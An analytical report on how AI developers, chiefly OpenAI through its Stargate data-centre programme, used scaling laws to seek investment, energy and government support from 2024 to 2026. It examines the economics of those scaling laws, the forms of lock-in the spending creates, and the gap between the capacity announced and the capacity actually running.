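# How AI developers used the case for scaling to seek capital, energy and state support

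## From scaling laws to requests for money, power and state help

Artificial intelligence (AI) developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build large language models, which learn to predict text from enormous amounts of it and can then answer questions, write software and carry out longer tasks. Building and running these models takes compute, the computing power of specialised chips in data centres. The leading developers hold that more compute will keep yielding more capable AI. Between 2024 and 2026 they took this claim, the scaling premise, to investors, electricity companies and governments. They raised hundreds of billions of dollars, asked for power plants and quicker permits, and presented themselves as national assets. Critics ask who will pay if the premise fails, or if it holds but the business built on it fails. They also ask whether existing commitments make it harder to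 slow or regulate the growth of AI.

The premise began as a laboratory measurement, and a good deal turns on what the laboratory measured.

### From compute to prediction error

AI developers need compute for training and inference. In training, chips adjust a model's parameters, the billions of internal numbers that determine its output, until it predicts text well. Inference means running the finished model for users, and every answer takes a little more compute. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, reported that the training compute of the leading models had doubled every six months for about a decade. Chip efficiency doubles roughly every two years, which explains only part of that growth. The rest came from spending, which almost tripled each year.

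A scaling law links this spending to a result. At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. Its prediction error, or loss, is low when it gave a high probability to the token that did come. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of very different sizes, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, and recorded the loss of each. Most of the team worked at OpenAI, and several of them, Dario Amodei included, later founded Anthropic. For a model of the best size for its compute budget, with enough data, they found

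L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

where L is the loss, C the training compute and C₀ a constant that they fitted to the measurements. The relation held over eight orders of magnitude of compute.

The constant cancels out when comparing two compute budgets. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, a reduction of about 11%. A hundred times the compute reduces it by 21%, and a thousand times by 29%. Halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times the compute. If chip prices stayed constant and one model cost $100 million to train, a model with 11% lower loss would cost $1 billion, and reducing the loss by another 11% would take a $10 billion model. The second reduction would also be smaller in absolute terms, because it starts from a lower loss.

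Kaplan and colleagues wrote that a power law implies diminishing returns, and that the curve must flatten at some point because no model can predict human text perfectly. They estimated that their equations would break down at roughly 9 × 10^23 arithmetic operations, give or take a factor of ten. Developers have since gone well past that range, though they had changed their training methods by then.

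Kaplan and colleagues had advised a developer with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models and concluded that size and text should grow in equal proportion, so about 3.2 times each. They attributed the difference largely to the earlier team's use of the same schedule for lowering the learning rate in runs of every length, which made the runs on less text perform worse than they could have. To test the new advice, they built Chinchilla on the same compute budget as an earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text, while Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher across a wide range of tests.

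Their formula for the loss also has a floor built into it:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A, B and the exponents are fitted constants. More compute shrinks the two fractions but not E, which represents the unpredictability of text itself.

The most important economic difference between the two models is that Chinchilla, at a quarter of Gopher's size, costs far less to run. This work produced a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the rule as optimal only for minimising loss at a fixed training budget, and developers who expect many users train small models far beyond it to save on inference. The best use of compute therefore depends partly on how many customers a company expects to have.

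Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, argues that the scaling laws show predictable but poor returns, since halving the error takes a million times the compute. Each step from OpenAI's GPT-2 to GPT-3 to GPT-4 took about 70 times the compute of the one before. On the estimates Ord uses, better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year, but they don't change the shape of the curve. Ord thinks people like Amodei were enthusiastic because they saw how much room there was to increase spending. Budgets in 2020 were so small that a large company could multiply them by thousands and might still gain more than it spent, if the resulting system was valuable enough.

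A small fall in loss may still matter a lot when a model is already close to the lowest loss it can reach. Kaplan and colleagues made that point, but left open whether lower loss would bring better performance at useful tasks. The formula alone can't show whether an 11% cut in loss is trivial or momentous.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) states that the consistency of scaling laws has led many developers and investors to treat them as guidance for major investment decisions. It cautions that the laws are "empirical regularities, not mathematical guarantees", and may fail at budgets nobody has tried. It also cautions that they predict technical measures, so usefulness and revenue may not rise smoothly with compute. Over 100 experts helped to prepare the report, with nominees from more than 30 countries.

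Their example is GPT-4.5, a very large model that OpenAI released in early 2025 and then discontinued, although it had improved about as much as the scaling laws implied. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, whose data end in March 2025, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) list it as the best performer of its period on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They also estimate how compute-efficient each model was relative to its developer's other models. By that measure, GPT-4.5 was less efficient than Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best performer of 2022–23. GPT-4.5's withdrawal is decent evidence that a developer can get the predicted technical gain and still decide that the product isn't worth running. It is weak evidence about scaling in general, since a company may drop a model simply because a smaller one does nearly as well for less money.

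### Altman's "Three Observations"

The step from prediction error to money appears most plainly in *Three Observations*, a short essay that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published in February 2025. The observations concern the economics of AI:

1. A model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources that go into training and running it.
2. The cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every twelve months, and lower prices lead to much more use.
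3. The social and economic value of a linear increase in intelligence is "super-exponential".

Altman concludes from the claim about value that OpenAI sees "no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future".

The claim about the logarithm loosely restates the scaling laws. Strictly, those laws concern loss and follow a power law, but over a few factors of ten a power law and a logarithm look alike. Taken alone, the claim is a reason to stop investing. If each added unit of intelligence costs ten times the last and is worth about the same, a sensible buyer stops after a few units. The buyer has reason to continue only if value grows at least as fast as cost, and the claim about value supplies that condition.

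The following table uses invented numbers in arbitrary units. Each row adds one unit of intelligence and costs ten times as much as the row before. The last three columns give its value under different assumptions.

| Units of intelligence added | Cost | Value rises by 30 each time | Value multiplies by 5 each time | Value multiplies by 5, then 15, then 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
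| 1 | 10 | 35 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 100 | 65 | 125 | 375 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 95 | 625 | 16,875 |

Only the last column shows super-exponential growth, in which the growth factor itself increases. Value that grows exponentially, at five times a step, still falls short of cost in the bottom row. Every column shows a profit in the first two rows, so a developer that has built two profitable models can't tell from its accounts which column it is in. It finds out only after paying for a much larger model.

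Gui and Dai (2026), in *Power Couple?*, put the same comparison into a formal model of AI and electricity. Reaching a capability x takes compute equal to x^(1+α), so a higher α means that compute rises faster with capability, and energy use rises in proportion to compute. If buyers' willingness to pay grows at least as fast as the energy needed, the developer in the model pushes to the frontier even when the extra electricity comes from fossil fuel. If it grows more slowly, energy costs hold the developer back. Gui and Dai think the first case may hold near today's frontier, but they assume how willingness to pay grows rather than measuring it.

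Altman's essay doesn't measure it either. The claim also falls short of an investment case in two ways. It concerns value to society, and a developer collects only the part that customers pay it. The falling prices in the second observation may shrink that part. If any given level of AI costs a tenth as much a year later, the company that spent most to reach it first has only a short time to charge for it. Altman would presumably answer, as the essay says, that cheaper AI brings many more users. Whether the added use makes up for lower prices depends on demand, which scaling laws don't predict.

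### The argument in five steps

The requests that developers made between 2024 and 2026 differ in size and tone, but they share a line of reasoning. No single company has set it out in this form:

1. Capability rises predictably with compute.
2. The added capability is worth more than it costs.
3. Developers must commit to capacity years before they need it.
4. They must build that capacity at home, before rivals build theirs.
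5. So government should clear the way, pay, or guarantee the debt.

The steps call for quite different kinds of evidence.

Many measurements support the claim that capability rises with compute. Mertens and colleagues compared the training compute of 809 models with their MMLU-Pro scores, rather than only with their loss. They estimate that with ten times the compute, a model that answers half the questions correctly would answer about 69%, and one that starts at 80% would reach about 90%. They attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute. Across all 809 models, they attribute only about a third to compute, and much of the rest to developers' own techniques and the quirks of individual models. These are statistical associations on one test, and the data end in early 2025.

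By then developers had begun to use compute in new ways. They let models reason at length before answering, which uses more inference, and they trained them further by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Ord (2025) argued in *How well does RL scale?* that reinforcement learning itself scaled poorly, that the growth of initial training had stalled, and that progress would come increasingly from longer reasoning. Four months later Bengio and colleagues reported that extra compute in initial training was still improving models, as were the newer methods. Even if Ord was right, developers would not necessarily need fewer data centres, because longer reasoning also requires chips each time a model answers.

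Judging whether the gain exceeds the cost requires revenue figures and experiments on real work. The economist Ali Merali has come closest to a scaling law for economic value, in two papers titled *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*. Merali (2024) gave 300 professional translators access to one of 13 models, or to none. Each tenfold increase in a model's training compute made them 12.3% faster and raised their earnings per minute by 16.1%. Merali (2025) tested more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, and found that a tenfold increase in compute cut task time by 6.3%. Models trained with more compute produced better work on their own, but the quality of the work people did with their help stayed flat from one model to the next.

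Something like a scaling law for value does exist, and it resembles the law for loss in that each tenfold increase in compute brings a roughly constant percentage improvement. A thousandfold increase would save the consultants about 18% of their time, which is far from super-exponential. The investment could still be profitable, because a developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over millions of users. Merali estimates that continued scaling could raise American productivity by about 20% over a decade. The results also don't refute Altman's super-exponential claim, which is mostly about systems that work alone, because the experiments didn't test such systems. Merali's participants used a plain chat window with few tools, and the quality of their work stayed flat as compute increased, which suggests that the people were the limit.

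In *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, Herrera (2026) describes AI as a chain from finance to infrastructure to capability to productivity, and argues that greater capability makes productivity gains possible but does not guarantee them. Bengio and colleagues also call the present scale of investment a bet on uncertain returns. They estimate that the compute for a frontier training run costs about $500 million, and that the next generation will cost $1–10 billion. If revenue disappoints, they expect companies to cut spending sharply, which would slow the growth of capability even if the scaling law still held.

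The case for committing early rests on construction schedules, grid queues and contract terms. It is hard to dispute that power plants take years to build. The weak point is the forecast a company uses to decide how much to order. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the largest training runs of 2030 will need 4–16 gigawatts of power, where one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. They also calculate that if algorithms improve at the upper end of current estimates, developers could by 2030 match existing capabilities with a tenth to a hundredth of the compute. A company that signs a long contract today has to guess whether it would respond to such gains by cancelling orders or by using everything it ordered to train a stronger model.

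The claim that a country must build computing capacity at home, and before its rivals do, combines economic and geopolitical arguments. Mertens and colleagues support part of it, in that they doubt any firm or country can keep a lead in AI without superior access to compute. But a company can get access by renting chips in an allied country, so the case for building at home needs other reasons, such as security, export rules or the risk that a foreign government cuts the supply. The same study also found that, among major developers, the compute needed to reach one modest MMLU-Pro score fell by a factor of 50 over the period. This limits the value of a lead, because rivals who can't reach the frontier can still match its earlier performance a little later, with less compute.

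The conclusion about government depends on a policy judgement as well as on facts, and it is in tension with the claim about value. If added capability is worth far more than it costs, private investors have good reason to pay for it themselves. This is not a problem for a developer who wants permits, because only the state can grant them. A developer who wants subsidies or guarantees must also argue that the benefits go largely to others, that the sums exceed what private lenders will risk, or, in a version that became common later, that national growth now depends on AI investment. The need for state help is also in question. Bengio and colleagues judge that the power supply already under construction in the United States can probably support training runs of about 10 gigawatts, so energy is unlikely to stop scaling before 2030. That estimate covers only training, and inference for a billion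 users would require additional power.

By 2025 the sums exceeded any laboratory's budget. The backers of Stargate, a data-centre plan, put its cost at $500 billion. Commitments this large have effects whether or not the five steps are sound.

### Lock-in and its four kinds

The economic idea of lock-in comes from the study of competing technologies. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, modelled a market in which each technology improves as more people adopt it, which economists call increasing returns. A small early lead, which may be due to chance, makes a technology better and so attracts the next adopter. *Path Dependence*, an article on the economic history site EH.Net, gives the example of railway gauge, the width of the track, which is worth more to a railway when more connecting lines use it. Arthur showed that an economy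 can settle in this way on a technology that is not the most efficient, and that ordinary taxes and subsidies may fail to dislodge it. Adopters can make lock-in worse by trying to choose what they expect others to choose.

Unruh (2000), in *Understanding carbon lock-in*, extended the idea from single technologies to whole systems. Unruh argued that industrial countries kept burning fossil fuel, even when cleaner options seemed to cost no more, because power stations, roads and engines had grown up together with the companies, regulators and laws around them. Each made the others harder to replace. Unruh called this carbon lock-in and described it as persistent but not permanent.

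Two of the sources of increasing returns that Unruh lists fit AI closely. The first is economies of scale, because a developer with more users spreads the cost of training over more people. The second is expectations, because when a large developer announces a campus, chip makers and utilities plan for the demand, their plans reassure lenders, and the next campus becomes easier to finance. Gui and Dai model another feedback loop, in which new renewable power meant to cut AI's emissions can also make more AI worth building and leave fossil plants running.

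Lock-in is a state in which past commitments make a change of course costly, whether or not the current course is still the best one. It differs from a sunk cost, which is money that a company has spent and can't recover, and which a rational manager ignores. Suppose a developer has paid $10 billion for a data centre. That money is gone whether or not the building stays open, so the decision to keep it open should depend on future income and running costs. Now suppose the developer has also promised to buy $1 billion of electricity a year for fifteen years. Closing the building wouldn't end that promise, so a rational manager has to count the future payments as a cost of changing course.

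Some economists define lock-in more strictly. An essay on FindLaw's reference site reserves the word for cases in which people are stuck with something inferior while a better alternative exists. By that standard, nobody can yet say whether AI is locked in, because nobody knows whether a slower or more frugal path would have been better. *Carbon Lock-In* (Seto, Davis and colleagues, 2016) treats lock-in in general as neutral, since it favours the status quo, which may be good or bad. The neutral sense is more useful for AI because one can ask how hard a change would be without first deciding whether it is wise.

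Seto and colleagues divide carbon lock-in into infrastructure, institutions and behaviour. For AI developers, four kinds of lock-in are more practical, because their ties are mostly deals, buildings, debts and alliances.

Contractual lock-in typically comes from a purchase commitment, which obliges a developer to pay for future capacity even if its own sales fall short. How tightly the commitment binds the developer depends on whether the developer may cancel, what cancelling would cost, and whether it may resell capacity it doesn't need.

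Physical lock-in comes from long-lived and specialised assets. Once a plant is built, its construction cost is sunk and its owner needs only to cover the running costs. A replacement must earn back its whole price, so the old plant can outcompete it for decades. Seto and colleagues note that coal plants can run for more than 50 years, and that people replace computers well before they need to. A data-centre campus combines long-lived energy assets with short-lived computers. Its chips may be gone within a few years, leaving behind a gas plant and a power line that another customer could use. In that case, the energy supply would be locked in far more firmly than AI.

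Financial lock-in comes from lenders, shareholders and guarantors who lose money if growth stops. Seto and colleagues distinguish stranded investment, where an asset closes before it has repaid its cost, from stranded profit, where it has repaid its cost but earns less than its owners hoped. The difference matters for AI because lost profit disappoints shareholders, while losses from unpaid debt can spread to banks and pension funds, and to taxpayers if the state has provided a backstop, a promise to pay when the borrower can't.

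Political lock-in arises when people acquire a reason to defend the existing course. Seto and colleagues observe that these people include not only the owners of polluting plants but also the owners of pipelines and refineries, whose assets are worth little without those plants. The counterparts in AI would be chip makers, utilities, builders and towns that have come to rely on the tax revenue. This kind of lock-in is the hardest to establish. It is easy to show that a group has an interest in blocking a law, but there must also be evidence that the group acted and that the law would otherwise have passed.

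Each of the four kinds obstructs some forms of regulation more than others. A rule that requires developers to test their models before release need not leave any chips idle, and a company with heavy debts could comply and still make its payments. A cap on training compute or a halt to new data centres would directly threaten the revenue that is supposed to pay for the contracts. A developer could honour every contract for the data centres it already uses without building more. But if it has signed for several times the capacity it now needs, failing to grow would itself breach the plan that lenders relied on.

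## Stargate: the $500 billion plan and its changing justification

OpenAI has signed for far more computing capacity than it runs, and it calls most of that capacity Stargate. The name appeared in the press in March 2024. Reuters' *Microsoft, OpenAI plan $100 billion data-center project, media report says* (2024) reported that Microsoft, then OpenAI's biggest backer, was discussing a supercomputer of that name for 2028, as part of a project that could cost $100 billion. Kahn (2024), in *Is Microsoft’s $100 billion ‘Stargate’ OpenAI supercomputer AI’s ‘Star Wars’ moment?*, wrote that this was 10 to 100 times the cost of any data centre Microsoft then had.

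The plan grew out of what Chris Malone, OpenAI's head of data centres, called "a very strong conviction about scaling laws" in *Building OpenAI's Stargate* (2025), a feature in the trade magazine DCD. If more compute gives a better model, and the chips in a training run work best close together, one enormous campus seems the obvious next step. OpenAI's first design called for 5 gigawatts, about as much as the whole Virginia data-centre market, the largest in the world. That turned out to be too big for a single machine. Keith Heyde, OpenAI's director of physical infrastructure, told DCD that a training site works best at 1–2 gigawatts, because in larger ones the network distances between chips are too long. OpenAI now expects to spread its largest training runs over several campuses.

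Sceptics replied in 2024 that only artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most mental work at least as well as a person, could justify spending $100 billion on one data centre. Kahn pointed out that Microsoft's contract gave it no rights to anything OpenAI's board declared to be AGI, so Microsoft needed a model that could repay the $100 billion without being declared AGI.

### The White House announcement

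The talks with Microsoft failed later that year. According to DCD, Microsoft had grown wary of spending so much on a company that was becoming a rival, and OpenAI thought Microsoft was slow. Donald Trump's election gave OpenAI another route. On 21 January 2025, the day after the inauguration, Altman joined Trump and the heads of SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, and Oracle, a cloud provider, to present a much larger plan.

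OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) describes a new company that intended to invest $500 billion over four years to build AI infrastructure for OpenAI in the United States. The company would begin deploying $100 billion "immediately". The initial equity would come from SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investor. SoftBank was responsible for finances and OpenAI for operations.

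Doubts about the money began at once. *OpenAI Stargate Joint Venture Demystified* (Patel, Knuhtsen and colleagues, 2025) reported Elon Musk's claim that SoftBank had secured well under $10 billion. According to DCD, Altman told colleagues that OpenAI and SoftBank would put in $19 billion each, and Oracle and MGX probably added $7 billion between them. That makes $45 billion, which is 9% of the $500 billion and less than half of what the partners had promised to deploy immediately.

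Developers usually borrow most of the cost of a data centre, so the shortfall is less damning than it looks. At the first Stargate site, in Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe raised $15 billion in debt and equity, including $9.6 billion in two loans from JPMorgan. But lenders lend against future rent, so the doubt is then whether OpenAI can pay its rent rather than whether SoftBank has the cash.

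Abilene helps explain the word "immediately", because Crusoe had started building there in June 2024, seven months before the announcement. Oracle had discussed leasing the site to Musk's AI company. DCD understood that Crusoe's executives were surprised by the news of Stargate. New sites took longer. In August 2025, SoftBank's finance chief blamed delays on drawn-out negotiations and decisions about locations, the Cyprus Mail reported.

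### A name that grew

While the joint venture stalled, OpenAI applied the Stargate name to more of its projects. In July 2025 it agreed with Oracle to develop another 4.5 gigawatts of capacity. *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* (OpenAI, 2025) redefined Stargate as the company's "overarching AI infrastructure platform", covering its deals with Oracle, SoftBank and the cloud company CoreWeave. By September, executives were telling reporters that Stargate included nearly everything OpenAI did with chips and data centres, even projects it had launched months before the White House event. They excluded Microsoft, according to the Cyprus Mail, although OpenAI had written in July that Microsoft would provide cloud services "including through Stargate".

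The pledge changed as well. The written announcement of January 2025 gave no figure for power. Six months later OpenAI described the same pledge as $500 billion "into 10 gigawatts". By April 2026 it said it had committed to "securing" 10 gigawatts by 2029, and it mentioned no sum. The later version was easier to meet, because a company can secure capacity by signing agreements, without first finding $500 billion to invest.

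In September 2025 OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank named five more sites: Shackelford County and Milam County in Texas, Doña Ana County in New Mexico, Lordstown in Ohio, and an undisclosed Midwestern site. They had received more than 300 proposals from 30 states. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI plans to build 5 giant U.S. ‘Stargate’ datacenters*, put Stargate's planned total at nearly 7 gigawatts and more than $400 billion over three years. The partners promised to reach the full 10 gigawatts by the end of 2025.

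In *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (29 April 2026), OpenAI announced that it had passed 10 gigawatts, having added more than 3 gigawatts in the previous 90 days. If the total was still below 13 gigawatts, OpenAI had fewer than 10 when those 90 days began and had missed the date it set in September, though it was still three years ahead of its 2029 target.

### How much of it exists

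OpenAI kept adding sites. In July 2026 it announced a 3.2-gigawatt campus in Georgia, and Collins (2026), in *OpenAI is spending $30 billion*, puts the cost at $30 billion. In August it leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company, according to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*. *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, is the best guide to construction. The group used satellite images and filings to check seven American sites in April. Its directory page *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* covers the only site in operation.

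| Stage | Capacity | What it consists of |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | About 23 GW | The 10 GW "secured" by April 2026, Georgia (3.2 GW) and the SB Energy campus (10 GW) |
| Contracted | At least 16 GW | Abilene (1.2 GW), the further Oracle deal (4.5 GW) and the SB Energy lease (10 GW) |
| Under construction | About 8 GW | The full planned size of five sites where building had begun by April 2026 |
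| Running | 0.6 to 0.8 GW | Abilene: 618 MW delivered by September 2026, and an estimated 824 MW since November |

The figures don't all measure the same thing. The Abilene figures in the bottom row cover only the computers. With cooling and lighting, the full site draws about 1.2 gigawatts. The bottom row also leaves out the capacity that OpenAI rents in existing data centres, mainly from Microsoft. The contracted total is a minimum, because OpenAI has not defined "secured", and some of the 10 gigawatts may rest on agreements it hasn't described. The construction row overstates progress, since several of the five sites had only foundations in April.

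Even so, far more capacity has been signed for than is running. A week before OpenAI announced that it had passed 10 gigawatts, Oracle put the working capacity at Abilene at 200 megawatts, a fiftieth of that. Epoch AI first counted four buildings there as running that month, but later cut the count to two. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* reports that nothing was online at that campus by July. Texas did not approve the campus's main gas plant, with 620 engines and 2,582 megawatts, until 19 November (Thomas 2026, *Texas Clears the Way*). An earlier permit had covered less than half of what the campus needs. In New Mexico, the state's land office blocked a gas pipeline in March, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that the site will reach full size in late 2028.

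Stargate was supposed to be fast, and the start at Abilene was. Crusoe finished two buildings in twelve months, quicker than any other project that the research firm Cleanview has measured. Then equipment failures took the site offline for days at a time in its first winter, and later buildings slipped. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* compares Abilene with a campus in Indiana that Amazon began for Anthropic at about the same time. Amazon used grid power and passed 1 gigawatt in March 2026. Crusoe's chief executive put the cost of its data centres, gas plants included and chips excluded, at $19.2 billion per gigawatt, against a typical $9–11 billion. (Georgia's $30 billion for 3.2 gigawatts falls in the typical range, so it probably excludes the chips as well.)

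OpenAI planned to expand the Abilene site to 2.1 gigawatts but dropped the plan in March 2026, and Microsoft took over the adjoining 900 megawatts. OpenAI was therefore not locked into its plans at that stage, at least while other companies were short of capacity. Its decision did not reduce the number of data centres in Abilene, because another tenant could use the site and its power supply.

### Three totals that count different things

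The $500 billion announced in January 2025 is a construction budget for buildings and chips in the United States over four years, whoever pays for them. At the seven sites that Epoch AI checked, Oracle or SoftBank will own the computers, and OpenAI will pay to use them.

The $1.4 trillion that Altman named in November 2025 is the total OpenAI had promised its suppliers, under Stargate and other cloud contracts. The largest that DCD lists are $300 billion to Oracle over five years, $250 billion to Microsoft, $38 billion to Amazon and $22.4 billion to CoreWeave, or about $610 billion in all. Agreements with chip makers presumably account for much of the rest. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom had together announced 26 gigawatts of chips for OpenAI, though Nvidia's part was only a letter of intent. The venture investor Tunguz added up the deals supplier by supplier and got $1.15 trillion between 2025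 and 2035. The $250 billion difference suggests that the word "commitment" was being used for agreements that varied widely in how binding they were.

The $750 billion reported in July 2026 is a forecast of what OpenAI will spend on computing through 2030. The Wall Street Journal obtained it from a person who knew the projections, and OODA Loop (2026) carried an extract. The forecast had been about $600 billion earlier in the year and rose because of new cloud deals. Ten months before the July report, according to Fortune (2025), OpenAI expected to spend a little over $150 billion on computing between 2025 and 2030. If the two forecasts cover the same costs, the estimate grew about fivefold over those ten months.

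These sums overlap, so adding them together would count some of the same computing capacity more than once. When Oracle buys chips for Abilene, the purchase is part of the $500 billion. When OpenAI pays Oracle to use those chips, the payment is part of the $1.4 trillion and, if made before 2031, of the $750 billion too. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Compute Spend Could Hit $600 Billion by 2030* compares the $1.4 trillion with a lower figure of $600 billion. The first covers commitments that can run past 2030 and the second is expected spending up to that date, so the lower figure does not represent a retreat.

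The totals also don't show who bears the risk, which depends on how long each contract lasts. Oracle has leased Abilene for fifteen years, but its $300 billion contract with OpenAI, which covers the further 4.5 gigawatts, lasts five years. If Oracle's leases at those newer sites are as long as the one at Abilene, it will need ten more years of income from OpenAI or another customer after the contract ends.

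### From national security to cost per task

Over eighteen months, OpenAI shifted its emphasis from one justification for Stargate to another, though it never withdrew any of them. Four of its texts show this change.

In the January 2025 announcement, OpenAI and SoftBank promised American leadership in AI, hundreds of thousands of jobs, re-industrialisation and a "strategic capability" for national security. This is the fourth of the five steps, that the country must build at home and before its rivals. The announcement contains no scaling law or demand forecast, and it links compute to capability only in a remark that the project was "critical on the path" to AGI. Two of the four funders were foreign, so "American" described the data centres' location more than their ownership. OpenAI made no request to government in the text and had little need to, because Trump promised at the event to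 act with "unprecedented speed and urgency".

Eight months later, in *Abundant Intelligence*, Altman based his case on a shortage of compute. He wrote that demand for AI was astonishing and would grow, and that OpenAI needed compute both to run its models and to improve them. With 10 gigawatts, AI might find a cure for cancer or tutor every student on earth. If compute was limited, he argued, the world would have to choose between them, "so let's go build". He wanted a factory that could produce a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week.

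Tutoring every student mostly requires running a good model for many people, so the need for chips rises roughly with the number of students. Curing cancer, by contrast, requires a capability that nobody had in 2025. No scaling law links 10 gigawatts to a cure, and Altman himself said only "maybe". At the $50 billion per gigawatt implied by OpenAI's own pledge, the factory's output of a gigawatt a week would cost $2.6 trillion a year, about five times Stargate's planned $500 billion.

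Altman also called more compute "the literal key to increasing revenue". That is true only while a company has more demand than it can serve. There is some evidence that OpenAI did, since it had just postponed a product launch outside the United States for lack of compute, according to people cited by the Cyprus Mail.

By April 2026 OpenAI's argument had become what it called a flywheel, in which more compute makes better models, better models attract more use, and revenue from that use pays for more compute. Geopolitics now took up only a sentence or two. OpenAI wrote far more about local schools, union labour and the water consumption at Abilene, since by then the people it had to persuade lived near the sites.

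The flywheel speeds up only if each round of spending brings in more than it cost. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion on chips that last four years. If the chips earn $3 billion a year after running costs, the developer gets back $12 billion and can buy more chips than before. If competition cuts that to $2 billion a year, it gets back $8 billion and needs new investors to keep buying as many chips. OpenAI was clearly relying on investors. *OpenAI expects compute spend of around $600 billion through 2030* (The Manila Times, 2026) reported that the company's revenue in 2025 was $13 billion and that Nvidia was close to investing another $30 billion in February 2026. It may be sensible for a young company to run at a loss while it grows. But the flywheel argument only explains how the spending could eventually pay for itself, and is not evidence that it does.

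OpenAI also wrote in April that building more compute, faster, was the only responsible way to meet demand. In July its finance chief, Sarah Friar, described another way, which was to serve users more cheaply. Engineers had used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the company's own models, to help cut the cost of serving users by 20%. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), which Friar signed, opens by stating that AI infrastructure "is not valuable because it is large". Friar wrote that technical and commercial milestones help determine when projects go ahead, and that OpenAI aims for the right capacity against "credible demand". Her account of these decisions does not mention America or its rivals.

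The essay appeared nine days after the report of the $750 billion forecast, while OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. The Wall Street Journal had described cloud spending as a source of tension between Altman and Friar. The forecast had just gone up, and prospective shareholders want to hear about discipline, so the change of tone may owe as much to the audience as to any change of plan. The essay still makes the investment case easier to test, because Friar names things that an outsider could in principle check, such as how fully OpenAI uses its new capacity and how quickly that capacity becomes productive.

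Friar also announced that OpenAI had cut the price of a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80%. OpenAI must now sell five times as much of it to earn the same revenue. The flywheel works only if Altman's second observation, that lower prices lead to much more use, continues to hold.

### A better score from the same model

One of Friar's examples is ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a system must work out the rules of unfamiliar puzzle games. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public tasks. Friar wrote that OpenAI then changed the software around the model, but not the model itself, so that the system kept its earlier reasoning and managed its working memory better. The score rose to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

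The result fits poorly with a simple reading of the first step, that capability rises predictably with compute. The score nearly tripled even though training compute stayed the same and the compute for each attempt almost certainly fell. Someone who used the first score to estimate the value of a larger data centre would have attributed the effect of a software fault to a shortage of chips.

However, it doesn't refute the step. A scaling law describes what happens when compute grows and methods stay fixed, and here the methods changed. A model trained on more compute might do better still with the same software. Some of the gain also seems to come from correcting a fault, which OpenAI can do only once, since a system that discards its own reasoning between moves will play badly however capable the model is. The tasks were also public and came from a single test, so developers can study them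 in advance.

OpenAI now gets the same work from a sixth of the output, but the result also leaves open whether it will need fewer chips or find enough new work to use them all. Friar expects it to find enough work.

### The sceptics

Some critics of Stargate questioned the case for scaling behind it. Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s Stargate may be tech’s biggest gamble ever* that Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of neural networks, had called the 2024 plan "the second worst AI investment in history", after self-driving cars, and warned of massive overinvestment in January 2025. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, suggested that the era of scaling might be over because the returns on compute were flattening. According to Latitude Media's summary of his view, the next advances would come from new algorithms and better use of existing data centres.

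Events have gone against Sutskever and Marcus on capability. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5, its most capable model at the time of release, at Abilene, and within three months had a successor that could help its engineers rebuild the software behind ChatGPT. Sutskever may still be right about where much of the improvement came from, since OpenAI hasn't published how much compute GPT-5.5 took or how a smaller version would have performed. Abilene had about 200 megawatts running when OpenAI announced the model, so GPT-5.5 supports scaling up to roughly that size but doesn't show what ten or fifty times as much power would bring. The Information made a similar point about the whole industry, which had barely begun to put a gigawatt on one campus and test whether denser clusters make better AI. Whether Marcus was right about the investment is also unsettled, because that depends on profit.

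Jonathan Koomey, who has studied the energy use of data centres since long before the AI boom, challenges a different step, the third, under which developers must commit years ahead. "Nobody has any idea" how much electricity AI will use in three to four years, he said in The New Republic's *What If Tech Execs Don’t Really Need All These Data Centers?*. American demand is growing for the first time in over a decade, but modestly, only partly because of data centres, and mostly in a few places such as Virginia and Georgia. Koomey sees no sign in this that the country is about to run out of power. If nobody can forecast demand that far ahead, having to order early is as much a reason for caution as for haste.

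Koomey could accept every claim about better models and still doubt the forecast. Evidence about demand is relevant to that doubt, and so far it favours OpenAI. The company had more than a billion users by July 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Uko, 2026) reports that in September the two companies were looking for small sites of 20–30 megawatts because their gigawatt campuses were late, a sign that their existing chips were not sitting idle.

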